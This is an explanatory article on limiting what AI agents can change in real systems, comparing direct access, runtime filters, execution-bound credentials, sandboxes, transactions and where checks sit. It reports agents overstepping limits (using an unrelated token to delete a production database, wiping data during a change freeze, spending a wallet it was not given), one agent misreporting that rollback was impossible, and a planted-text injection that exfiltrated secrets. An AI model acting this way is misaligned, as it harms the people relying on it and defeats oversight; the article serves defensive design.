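# Constraining what AI agents do: direct access, runtime filters and policy bound to execution

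## How an agent's decision becomes a change in a system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Companies use agents to edit customer records, issue refunds, deploy code and run cloud servers. These actions cause state mutations (lasting changes to a system), some of which are irreversible.

Builders control such changes in three broad ways. Under direct mutation, the agent's request changes the system at once, using credentials (keys or tokens that prove a program's right to act) that the agent or its tools already hold. A runtime filter checks each action just before it runs, then allows, blocks or alters it, or escalates it to a person. Under execution-bound enforcement, the agent can only propose a change, and approval grants authority for that change alone, for a limited time.

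*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) provides a case for comparing them. It simulates an agent that proposes to terminate a cloud server because the server looks unused, although other programs still depend on it. Suppose a user had asked this agent to cut the monthly bill.

### From the request to the terminated server

The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. The model has already made calls that returned a list of servers and their usage figures, and one server shows almost no load. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a termination function and gives the server's identifier. Nothing has changed in the cloud yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's own code, often an agent framework, extracts the arguments, runs the function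 and returns the result to the model, and this loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A few tools, such as web search and code execution, can run on Anthropic's servers instead. Those have usually finished before the application receives the response, so the builder can't check the call before it runs.

The termination function turns the call into a web request to the cloud provider, here Amazon Web Services (AWS). The request contains the action's name, `TerminateInstances`, the server's identifier and proof of the caller's identity, which comes from the function's credential. According to He and Yu, cloud agents typically work through long-lived accounts with broad permissions, so the same credential would also work for terminating many other servers.

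When a request arrives, AWS authenticates the caller, assembles what it calls the request context and checks it against the account's policies. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an explicit denial in any policy overrides a permission. The context, described in AWS's *Processing the request context*, covers the caller, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as its tags, and circumstances such as the time and the network address. It does not include the user's purpose or the programs that depend on the server. A tag reading "production" could provide a hint, but only if someone had attached it and written a rule that refers to it.

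The request is well formed and the key has the required permission, so AWS terminates the server. AWS's *TerminateInstances* describes this step as "permanent and irreversible". It erases the data on the server's temporary storage and deletes any attached disk whose settings call for deletion. The interface offers a dry run, but this tests only whether the caller has permission, so it would not reveal that programs on the busy server were about to fail.

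Every check on this path passed, but the outcome was still wrong. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes permissions from grants. A permission is a rule that allows a specific operation. A grant is the part of the user's authority that the user delegates for a task, under stated conditions. The key had the permission, but no component on the path determines whether "cut the bill" granted authority to destroy a working server. This gap arises because users state a goal and the agent picks the operations. Stopping the server might have served the same goal, and a stopped server keeps its main disk and can start again.

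### Instructing and enforcing

The easiest remedy is to add the sentence "Never terminate a server that other programs use" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application sends to the model. The sentence enters at the start of the path, as part of the model's input. A language model generates its output by drawing from a probability distribution that depends on the input, so the sentence makes the forbidden call less likely. If the model produces the call anyway, the framework parses it and runs the function as before, because no later step takes the sentence into account.

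Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, formalise the difference by treating a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ). The function gives the probability that carrying out a proposed action s violates the policy, given the agent's identity A, the steps P it has taken so far and the state Σ that the organisation's agents share. Ordinary access control is a narrow case that usually depends only on A and the type of action, and returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. A prompt is not a case of this function, because it affects which actions the model is likely to propose but does not evaluate the one it proposes.

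How much this matters depends on how often models disobey. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even a cancellation that the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. Reddy and colleagues then placed four short deterministic checks in front of the tools that write data. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result has not been replicated and has a wide margin of error.

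*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the same benchmark. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and had the policy in their prompt throughout. In half of the trials, a runtime filter called FORGE also checked each action. Over four trials of each task with each model, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 task-model combinations for airline and 72 of 342 for retail, and blocked nothing in the remaining combinations, almost four fifths of the total.

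A filter may block an action that violates no policy because the rule it applies is faulty. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote was right in only 5% of the cases where it fired. Still, in the combinations where FORGE intervened, average success was 31.1 percentage points higher with the filter in the airline tasks and 8.3 points higher in retail, which suggests that many of the blocks were correct.

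Instructions do worse when someone works against them. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, a document contained planted text posing as a compliance audit. The agent's prompt warned it against leaking data, but it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the filter in place, the attack failed every time. Five trials of one scenario are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed in general, but they show that other text in the same input can override a prompt's instructions.

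Models have improved since these experiments. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegated tasks, includes newer ones such as GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent broke an instruction even though the final state and final response passed every check. Most often the instruction concerned wording and format, when to ask for clarification, or which procedure to follow, and breaking one of these is much less serious than deleting a server. A prompt is still worth writing because it reduces the number of bad calls that other controls have to catch, but even a low rate of disobedience is a risk when a call is irreversible.

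### Policy, engine and enforcement point

To stop a call with certainty, a builder needs a policy and software that applies it. Policy here means explicit rules, kept outside the model, that define which actions the agent may take under which conditions. The policy engine is the software that evaluates a request against these rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point is the place in the system where that decision stops or releases the action. NIST, the US standards agency, separates the deciding component from the enforcing one in much the same way in its *Glossary*, whereas Kaptein and colleagues use "policy engine" for both together.

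If the framework consults the engine only when the agent asks for it, the engine can return a correct refusal and the server can still go down. Kaptein and colleagues call this arrangement voluntary compliance. In their terms, compliance is enforced only when no action can run without passing through the check.

This idea is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor: a component that validates every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. The panel made three demands on whatever mechanism implements it:

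- It must be tamper proof, since a mechanism that a user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody has grounds to believe that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the demands to a Honeywell machine of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, such as when reading or writing files. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

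All three demands apply to agents. The first would not be met if the cost-cutting agent could write to the policy file. The second, which security engineers call complete mediation, becomes harder to meet because a single agent action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, as Zhou and Zhang point out. If the agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the same AWS key, it has a second route to `TerminateInstances` that a check on the termination function does not cover. The third is easier to meet with short deterministic rules than with a second language model as the judge, since nobody can test such a model completely.

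### The server under each design

With direct mutation, the call follows the path described above. The model has the usage figures it requested, the function has an identifier and a key, and AWS has its request context, but none of them has the list of dependent programs. The builder can still stop the call at the target by withholding the permission to terminate or by turning on termination protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse the call for a particular server. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* gives the default as off. Both measures are easy to set up and neither depends on the model's judgement, but someone has to decide on them in advance, and an agent without the permission cannot remove servers that are idle. If one request names servers in two data-centre zones and one of those servers is protected, AWS reports a failure but still terminates the servers in the other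 zone, so an error message does not prove that nothing changed.

A runtime filter pauses the finished call before the function runs. At a minimum, it has the tool's name and the server's identifier, but with only those it can't distinguish this termination from a legitimate one. A builder can also give the filter access to current data, as in the airline experiment, where the checks read the database. A filter for the cloud agent could similarly check a map of which programs use which servers. It would then block the call and return the reason, and the agent could look for another way to save money. Once the filter releases a call, the function runs with its usual broad key, as does anything that bypasses the filter to reach AWS.

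In the execution-bound design, the agent's tools hold no key that can terminate anything. The agent submits a proposal that names the server and the intended change, and a policy engine checks it against current data on dependencies and traffic. In the simulation by He and Yu, the engine rejected the proposal. Had it approved, the system would have issued a short-lived credential for that action on that server, and AWS would have refused any call beyond that scope. The design can therefore stop a mistake during evaluation or at the target, but it has no special protection against a bad approval. If the dependency map is out of date, or if nobody wrote a rule about dependencies, the engine approves the proposal and the credential permits the termination of the wrong server. He and Yu list the reliance on hand-written policies as a limitation.

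The three-way comparison also comes from the April 2026 OpenKedge paper, which uses it to argue for OpenKedge, a system of the third design. The paper compares OpenKedge with seven alternatives, including ReAct, a method that alternates a model's reasoning with tool calls; Toolformer, a model that learned to call tools; AARM, a specification for intercepting actions at run time; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the paper credits only with pattern checks on commands.

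| Approach | Changes the system directly | Takes context into account | Safe with several agents | Governs the change itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-based systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| Workflow engines | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ReAct agents | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Toolformer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent frameworks | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| AARM | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
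| Claude Code | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| OpenKedge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These entries are claims to test, because they are two people's judgements of their own system and its rivals, under headings that match the features they built. Palumbo and colleagues publish a similar table with five different headings, in which only FORGE gets full marks. FORGE is a runtime filter that follows data across several agents, so the low marks for context may describe particular filters better than filters in general.

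The server case does not show whether the second design or the third is better. OpenKedge rejected the termination before issuing any credential, and a runtime filter with the same dependency map and rule would also have stopped the call. The narrow credential would matter if the engine approved the removal of an idle server and a faulty function then sent the identifier of a busy one. Even then, the protection would depend on how the builder assembled the system. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), another proposal of the third kind, states that its rules for releasing authority do not by themselves give an implementation the properties of a reference monitor. A single forgotten key with the old broad permissions could be used to bypass those rules.

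## Giving the agent direct access and limiting the damage

Under direct mutation, the agent's call takes effect immediately, so the builder has to set every limit in advance. The builder first lists the changes the agent can make and records whether anyone can reverse each one, whether its effect stays inside the company, and which credential the agent uses to make it. The table lists these details for the cost-cutting agent, assuming its owner also lets it edit a schedule, send email and buy capacity.

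| Change | Reversible? | Internal or external | Credential | Limit to set first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file that schedules servers | Yes, from the previous version | Internal | Code repository token | Write access to one repository |
| Stop a server | Yes, but users lose service meanwhile | Internal, or external if customers use it | Cloud key | Listed servers only |
| Terminate a server | No | Internal, or external if customers use it | Cloud key | Withhold the permission |
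| Delete an old disk backup | Only if the provider delays deletion | Internal | Cloud key | Turn on delayed deletion, or withhold |
| Commit to a year of discounted capacity | No, or only at a cost | External | Cloud key with billing rights | Leave purchases to a person |
| Email a server's owner | No | Depends on the address | Mail token | Company addresses only |
| Cancel an outside monitoring service | Partly, since old data may be gone | External | The vendor's key | Withhold the key |
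| Run a shell command | Depends on the command | Either | Every key the command can read | A sandbox that holds no keys |

The cloud key appears in four rows. If the same key covers all four, an agent that only needs to stop servers can also terminate them.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out. Customers of the hosting company Railway used to have 48 hours to restore a storage volume they had deleted through the dashboard, but a deletion through the programming interface (API) took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An inventory with a single row for "delete a volume" would have been wrong about one of the two methods.

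The credential column has to include keys the agent can find, as well as those the builder issued. An agent that runs on a laptop typically inherits the user's files, network access and any credentials in memory (Ableidinger, 2026, *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*). During a test at OpenAI in June 2026, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay for something its task required. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the model's written reasoning raised the question of permission and then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

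### The case for direct access

Direct access is the simplest and fastest of the three designs. The builder doesn't have to write rules for a second component, keep it running or debug it. Direct access also avoids faulty rules that block useful work, as one of the airline checks by Reddy and colleagues did. A filter often has nothing to stop, as in most of the FORGE trials.

Companies also have decades of practice in limiting the harm that people and scripts do by mistake. They restrict access rights, isolate risky programs, try changes on test copies and keep backups. These measures work whether the caller is a person, a script or a language model. Existing software also depends on direct access. Railway's API runs any change that an authenticated caller requests, and Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment scripts have always relied on this.

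Amazon has defended a version of this position. In December 2025 a system that AWS customers use was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that a misconfigured access role caused the outage, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder, citing Amazon's comments, reports that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region and that no customer inquired about it.

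If Amazon is right, the remedy is to correct the role, and the agent needs no special treatment. But Amazon also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the systems that customers use).

### Two deleted databases

Two other cases show how well the ordinary limits work. The more instructive one happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased three months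 of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups.

Nobody had given the agent a token for deleting the volume, but it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. The staging environment offered no protection because the token also worked on production. The 48-hour undo did not help either, because the agent used the API instead of the dashboard. Deleting the volume also appeared to delete its backups, but the data survived because Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of contact between its chief executive and Crane, but the disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

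A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion, and a delay in the API would have made it easy to undo. Railway added the delay within days, so deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

The earlier case, in July 2025, involved Replit, a platform on which an agent builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was trying it out and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent was working in development but could write to the production database, and nothing enforced the instruction to freeze changes. Separating the development and production databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV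 that the company had begun to do this automatically.

Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had told him a rollback would not work. After a failure, the person in charge should therefore check the recovery tools directly instead of relying on the agent's description of them.

Both recoveries support the case for direct access, since ordinary backups limited the loss. But neither company could count on that outcome. PocketOS depended on copies it did not manage, and other victims have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, so the show could not air. An undo period also helps only if someone notices the change in time, and a 48-hour delay would have expired long before OpenAI discovered the wallet payment.

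### What roles and keys can express

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "billing analyst", and assigns the role to accounts. An agent should have its own account and role. If it borrows an engineer's role, it also gets every permission the engineer was given by mistake. The new role should contain the permissions that the inventory shows the agent's tasks require, minus the irreversible ones it can do without.

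A key can grant narrower access than a role. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited further to a single environment. Railway also lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. PocketOS had the broadest kind of token, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made this the easiest choice.

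The three tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a caller can act but not what it can do there. If the token had to manage domains in production, limiting it to that environment might still have allowed the caller to delete the production volume. A safe token for this job would also have to be limited to operations on domains. The builder can also make the token expire after minutes, which limits how long it is useful if it leaks.

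Even a perfectly narrow key can only restrict requests one at a time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two rules for transfers within a company. The first denies any transfer above 10 credits, which the software can check from the request alone. The second denies any transfer that would take the team's spending over the past 24 hours above the team's budget, so the software needs a running total that changes with every payment. Under the first rule alone, an agent could send 9 credits a hundred times. Refund limits that depend on a customer's history and bookings that depend on the seats left also require information beyond the request itself.

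He and Yu list five ways in which direct mutation fails:

- The system ignores recent updates and other circumstances.
- Several actors make conflicting changes.
- The model invents or misjudges an action.
- The agent acts on outdated information.
- A broad, permanent credential lets an action exceed its purpose.

Keys with narrow permissions fix the last of these problems. They also reduce the harm from a misjudged action, but they don't improve the agent's judgement or stop an outdated decision that the agent has permission to carry out.

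Limits on the agent's rights also do not help when a person carries out its suggestion. At Meta, an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee who followed the advice exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. The relevant access rights belonged to the employee, not the agent. A backup would not have helped either, because restoring data does not undo its exposure.

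### Sandboxes and test copies

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can read or change, which network addresses it can reach and which operating system functions it can use. It suits the last row of the inventory because it limits the effects of a shell command without predicting what the command does. The sandbox in Cordon, a research system from Tsinghua University and partners, has typical settings: a command can read the system files it needs, but it can write only to a temporary working folder and has no network access by default. If a tool needs the network, its traffic goes through a local program that permits only listed hosts. With these settings, the PocketOS agent could not have sent its request unless someone had put Railway's API on the list.

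However, a sandbox treats all changes inside its boundary alike. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that deletes many files in a folder where the agent is allowed to work. The sandbox lets it run because each deletion is local and permitted. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code did something similar to a developer's files. At that speed, a person watching has little chance to intervene.

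An agent working in a test copy can make mistakes without harming the real system, provided that its credentials work only in the copy. But for its work to be useful, someone must eventually apply some of its changes to the real system, and neither a sandbox nor a test copy provides a way to choose them.

### Staging a task and undoing it

Database transactions solve a related problem. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect, when it commits, or all disappear, when it aborts. Two systems from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, apply this idea to tool calls. Atomix, built by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (*Atomix*, 2026), is a layer between agents and their tools. Both systems treat a task, or a meaningful part of one, as the unit that must succeed or fail as a whole. They combine four techniques, which a builder can also use separately.

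Cordon writes the agent's file changes to shadow copies in a separate area and keeps a list that maps each real path to its new contents or to a mark for deletion. When the agent reads a file again, it gets the changed version, so it can continue as if the change were real. Other programs still read the original. On commit, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real folder, and on abort it discards them. Cordon can't determine in advance which files a shell command will touch, so it copies the working folder, runs the command on the copy and records the differences. This is slow to start when the folder is large.

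**Queued effects.** An email or a message to another service has no shadow copy, so the system holds it back. Cordon puts it in an outbox that records its destination, its content, the earlier results the agent derived it from, and whether someone has approved it. Atomix notifies the agent that the message is queued. Queuing works if the agent can continue without a reply. If the next step needs a payment's confirmation number, for example, the builder has to split the task at that point.

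**Compensating actions.** Atomix lets a change run immediately if the agent needs the real result, and stores an action that offsets it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through immediately but holds the email in a queue. If the flight booking fails, Atomix deletes the email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order, since a later step may depend on an earlier one. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and anyone who checked its availability in the meantime saw one room fewer.

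**Retry keys.** When a payment request times out, either the request never arrived or the payment went through and the reply was lost. If the payment went through and the agent tries again, the company pays twice. To prevent this, the software attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request and reuses it for every retry. A receiver that has already handled that key returns the stored result instead of paying again. The tool's wrapper should create the key, as it does in Atomix, because a model may phrase the same request differently the second time.

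A crash can leave the same uncertainty. Cordon records every change before committing it. After a restart, it compares this record with the files and either completes the commit or rolls it back. If a message may already have been sent, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for someone to resolve.

### Why a sent email stays sent

Rolling back to an earlier state requires control over the system that holds it. Once an email has been sent, a copy sits on the recipient's server, and the recipient may have read it. The sender can send a correction, but that does not remove the first message. Similarly, a refund does not undo a payment. It is a new payment in the opposite direction, and it depends on a recipient or a bank that may refuse, charge a fee or no longer have the money. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore class refundable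 purchases as reversible at a cost, and transfers and emails as irreversible. Atomix releases irreversible effects only when the whole transaction commits.

They tested this with a task that combined reversible steps with an email to a real mail sink. In 500 trials, one of five problems should have cancelled the email: a tool failed, the agent abandoned its plan for another, its information became outdated, a final check rejected the task, or the task timed out. Each problem occurred in 100 trials.

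| Recovery method | Cancelled emails that went out anyway, of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |
| Separate "try" and "confirm" steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, with the email held back | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In another 500 trials in which the email should have gone out, every method sent it, so Atomix's gate blocked no useful messages here. All three methods that scored zero held the email back, which explains their scores. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work because it needs 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 for separate try and confirm steps and 30 for locks with a log. They wrote all the versions themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how concisely they coded the alternatives.

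In these trials, an email was wrong because the task it belonged to had failed. If the task succeeds, Atomix sends the email even if it contains a false statement. Builders can attach a check on the content, but Atomix does not supply one.

Holding effects back also does not make a group of them atomic. If a task ends with two payments and the second fails permanently, the first has already gone through. Software above the tools cannot prevent this unless the outside services support a joint commit, which ordinary mail servers and most web interfaces do not. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which effects went out and which did not.

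### How well the transactions worked

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery from failed tool calls on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They used GPT-4.1 and made each call fail with a set probability. At 30%, a rate chosen to strain the system rather than resemble normal operation, the agent with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate changes. Most of the alternatives completed between zero and two. Returning to a saved point and retrying did essentially as well as Atomix, completing 16. This simpler method may be enough for tasks whose effects are all reversible, but in the email test its retries sent messages again.

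Unlike Atomix, Cordon examines the content of a task before the commit. In one example, an agent investigates an outage, reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each call looks reasonable, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon tracks which results the agent used to produce others, and checks this chain along with the waiting message. In the cleanup example, it counts the staged deletions and aborts because they exceed the policy's limit. This final check is a runtime filter, but it evaluates the combined effect of many calls after they have run on a copy.

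Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a harmful effect built in, such as a mass deletion, a leaked secret or a change to a sensitive file. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 of these effects, detected 5 only after they had occurred and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

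That score is weak evidence of Cordon's miss rate in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, and the test defines violations by the same rules that Cordon enforces. They also tested whether Cordon blocks harmless work, using parts of two standard benchmarks. With Cordon, the agent's success rate went from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They regard the difference on τ-bench as within the variation between measurements.

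The rollback results are easier to generalise, because they involve no judgement about harm. In 15 trials, a scripted agent made a bad change, Cordon undid it, and a test checked whether work could resume. It could in all 15, and the rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Most developers track versions of their code with a program called Git. Its restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work could resume in none of the trials. The command restores only the files Git tracks, and the agent had also created others. When Git's cleanup command was added, work could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. In the other three, the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git does not fully record. A builder who marks "edit code" as reversible because the code is in Git should therefore test the restoration first.

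Cordon's effect on workflow time depends on whether the reviewer approves risky actions at the commit. When the reviewer approved all of them, mean workflow time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because the task ended early. Workflows with nothing to reject would not be shortened in this way.

Both systems protect only what passes through them, and only if someone has described the tools correctly. In one test of Atomix, a wrong label on an effect let 17 of 200 irreversible actions escape. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that Cordon can observe. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request with curl, a general command for web traffic, rather than a dedicated tool for managing volumes. A transaction layer wrapped only around the agent's named tools would have recorded a shell command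 but not prevented the deletion.

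## Choosing where to check an action

A runtime filter can stop only the calls that reach it, so its position determines which actions it covers. The cost-cutting agent's request to terminate a server starts in the model's reply and passes through the agent framework, the tool's code and the network before reaching AWS. A builder can check and block the request at any of these stages. An early check has the most information about the task, but a later one catches requests from more sources.

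*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares four positions for checking an action. This February 2026 specification sets out what a checking system must do and leaves others to build one. The compliance software company Vanta has since donated it to the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. Errico co-chairs the group that now develops it, according to the Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*.

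| Position of the check | What the builder must control | Resistance to bypass | Information about the session | Effort to install | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | The agent's code | Medium | Full | Medium | Low |
| Gateway between agent and tools | The network | High | Limited | Low | Medium |
| Operating system | The host machine | Very high | None | None | Very low |
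| Hook offered by the agent's vendor | The policy only | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Low, if offered | Medium |

These ratings are Errico's judgements. The specification contains no measurements of delay and names them as future work.

### Inside the agent framework

A framework hook is a function that the framework calls at a fixed point in the agent's loop. To stop an action, it has to run after the model produces a tool call and before the tool starts. At that point it can read the user's original request, the conversation, the call's exact arguments and, in some frameworks, the model's written reasoning. The builder needs access to the agent's code and must keep the hook working as the framework changes.

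LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph agent library, provides such a hook for human review. The builder lists the tools that need review. When the model calls one of them, the framework saves the agent's state and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call. Tools that aren't on the list run without review, so calls to a new tool go unreviewed until someone lists it.

A builder can also attach a condition so that only some calls to a tool pause for review. The framework evaluates this condition again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even though the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose a person has to review terminations only for servers above a certain load. If a server's load drops below that level while the reviewer is deciding, the agent terminates the server even if the reviewer says no. The condition should therefore depend only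 on the call's arguments, which stay the same.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), uses the word "guardrail" for checks that differ greatly in what they can prevent. An input guardrail examines the user's message. By default it runs at the same time as the agent to save time, so a tool may already have run when the guardrail reports a problem, but developers can make the agent wait for the check. An output guardrail examines the final answer, after the tools have finished. Only a tool guardrail runs directly before a tool, and it can skip the call and send the model a message explaining why.

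Tool guardrails cover functions that the builder has defined. They don't apply to tools hosted by OpenAI or to the built-in tools for shell commands, file patches and computer control. A newer version of OpenAI's documentation adds that they also don't apply when one agent hands a task to another. A tool guardrail would therefore not have examined the PocketOS agent's shell command. For shell commands, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for approval. It also advises builders to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect, because input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last.

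The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open source in April, puts a policy engine in the same position and connects it to many frameworks. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, meaning software that runs alongside the agent's own code. The document recommends adding containers and network rules in case an agent bypasses this layer.

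Each framework has its own hooks, so a company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same rule three times. To solve this, Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification to the toolkit in June 2026. It defines eight points in an agent's run, from startup to shutdown, at which a framework can check a policy. In one example, the same policy file stops an agent from emailing outside recipients whether the agent is written in Python or runs on Node, a JavaScript platform. But the specification relies on each framework's existing hooks, so the shared policy doesn't cover a tool that bypasses them. The framework also still has to apply the policy's decision.

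AARM supports framework hooks, which run inside the agent framework, but Errico's threat model assumes that an attacker may have compromised that framework. Anderson's first requirement was that nobody should be able to tamper with the checking mechanism. A hook meets this requirement only if the agent can't change the code or settings of the program the hook runs in. Hooks are therefore better suited to catching a model's mistakes than to containing an agent that can run arbitrary code in the same environment.

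### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate server that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and forwards the permitted ones. In AARM's version, the calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. The builder only has to change the address the agent sends its calls to. The gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and a description of their expected format. It receives the user's request only if the application sends it, which Errico recommends doing at the start of each session.

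Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, uses this design. Its policy feature left preview in March 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security teams can change the rules without changing the agent's code. Once a builder attaches a policy engine to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. The list of tools it gives the agent also omits any that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't try to call them.

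AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for a separate gateway. Checks written into the code of many tools are stronger than a prompt but hard to audit, and a gateway keeps them in one place. A rule at the gateway can also combine data the model can't alter with data from the model's own call. In AWS's bulk discount example, the customer's status comes from a signed identity token and the order size comes from the call.

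AWS limits the guarantee to traffic that goes through the gateway. Errico lists what falls outside: direct web requests, database connections, local files, shell commands and tools that use another protocol. The table's "low" effort therefore covers only changing an address. To get the "high" resistance, the builder also has to configure the network so that the agent can't reach the tools any other way.

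### The operating system

Programs open files, start other programs and connect to network addresses by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system. On Linux, eBPF lets a builder run small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where security modules can refuse a call. Checking actions there covers shell commands and tools that nobody has wrapped, without changes to the agent's code. An action avoids these checks only if someone compromises the kernel or the program runs on another machine.

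Kernel-level checks lack information about what an action means. If the cost-cutting agent stops one server and terminates another, the kernel handles two encrypted connections to the same AWS service, so it can block both or neither. Errico therefore recommends kernel-level checks for fixed prohibitions, such as protected files and known malicious addresses, but does not accept them alone as a complete AARM system.

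The "none" for installation effort means only that the agent needs no changes. The builder must still control the host and write rules in terms of files, addresses and system calls. The kernel monitor also needs information from a hook or a gateway to relate what it observes to a task.

### The service that makes the change

The last place to check an action is the target itself, such as the cloud provider, database or payment system. A check there covers the target's own operations no matter who requests them or by what route, as AWS's termination protection does. The target also has current data about what is about to change, but it usually doesn't have the user's request or a record of what the agent has read elsewhere.

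Errico mentions checks on the tool side mainly as a fallback for companies that use someone else's agent. They are also valuable when the builder owns the service, because a new agent or a forgotten script can't bypass them. But each service needs its own check, and if another company runs the service, the customer can use only the settings that company offers.

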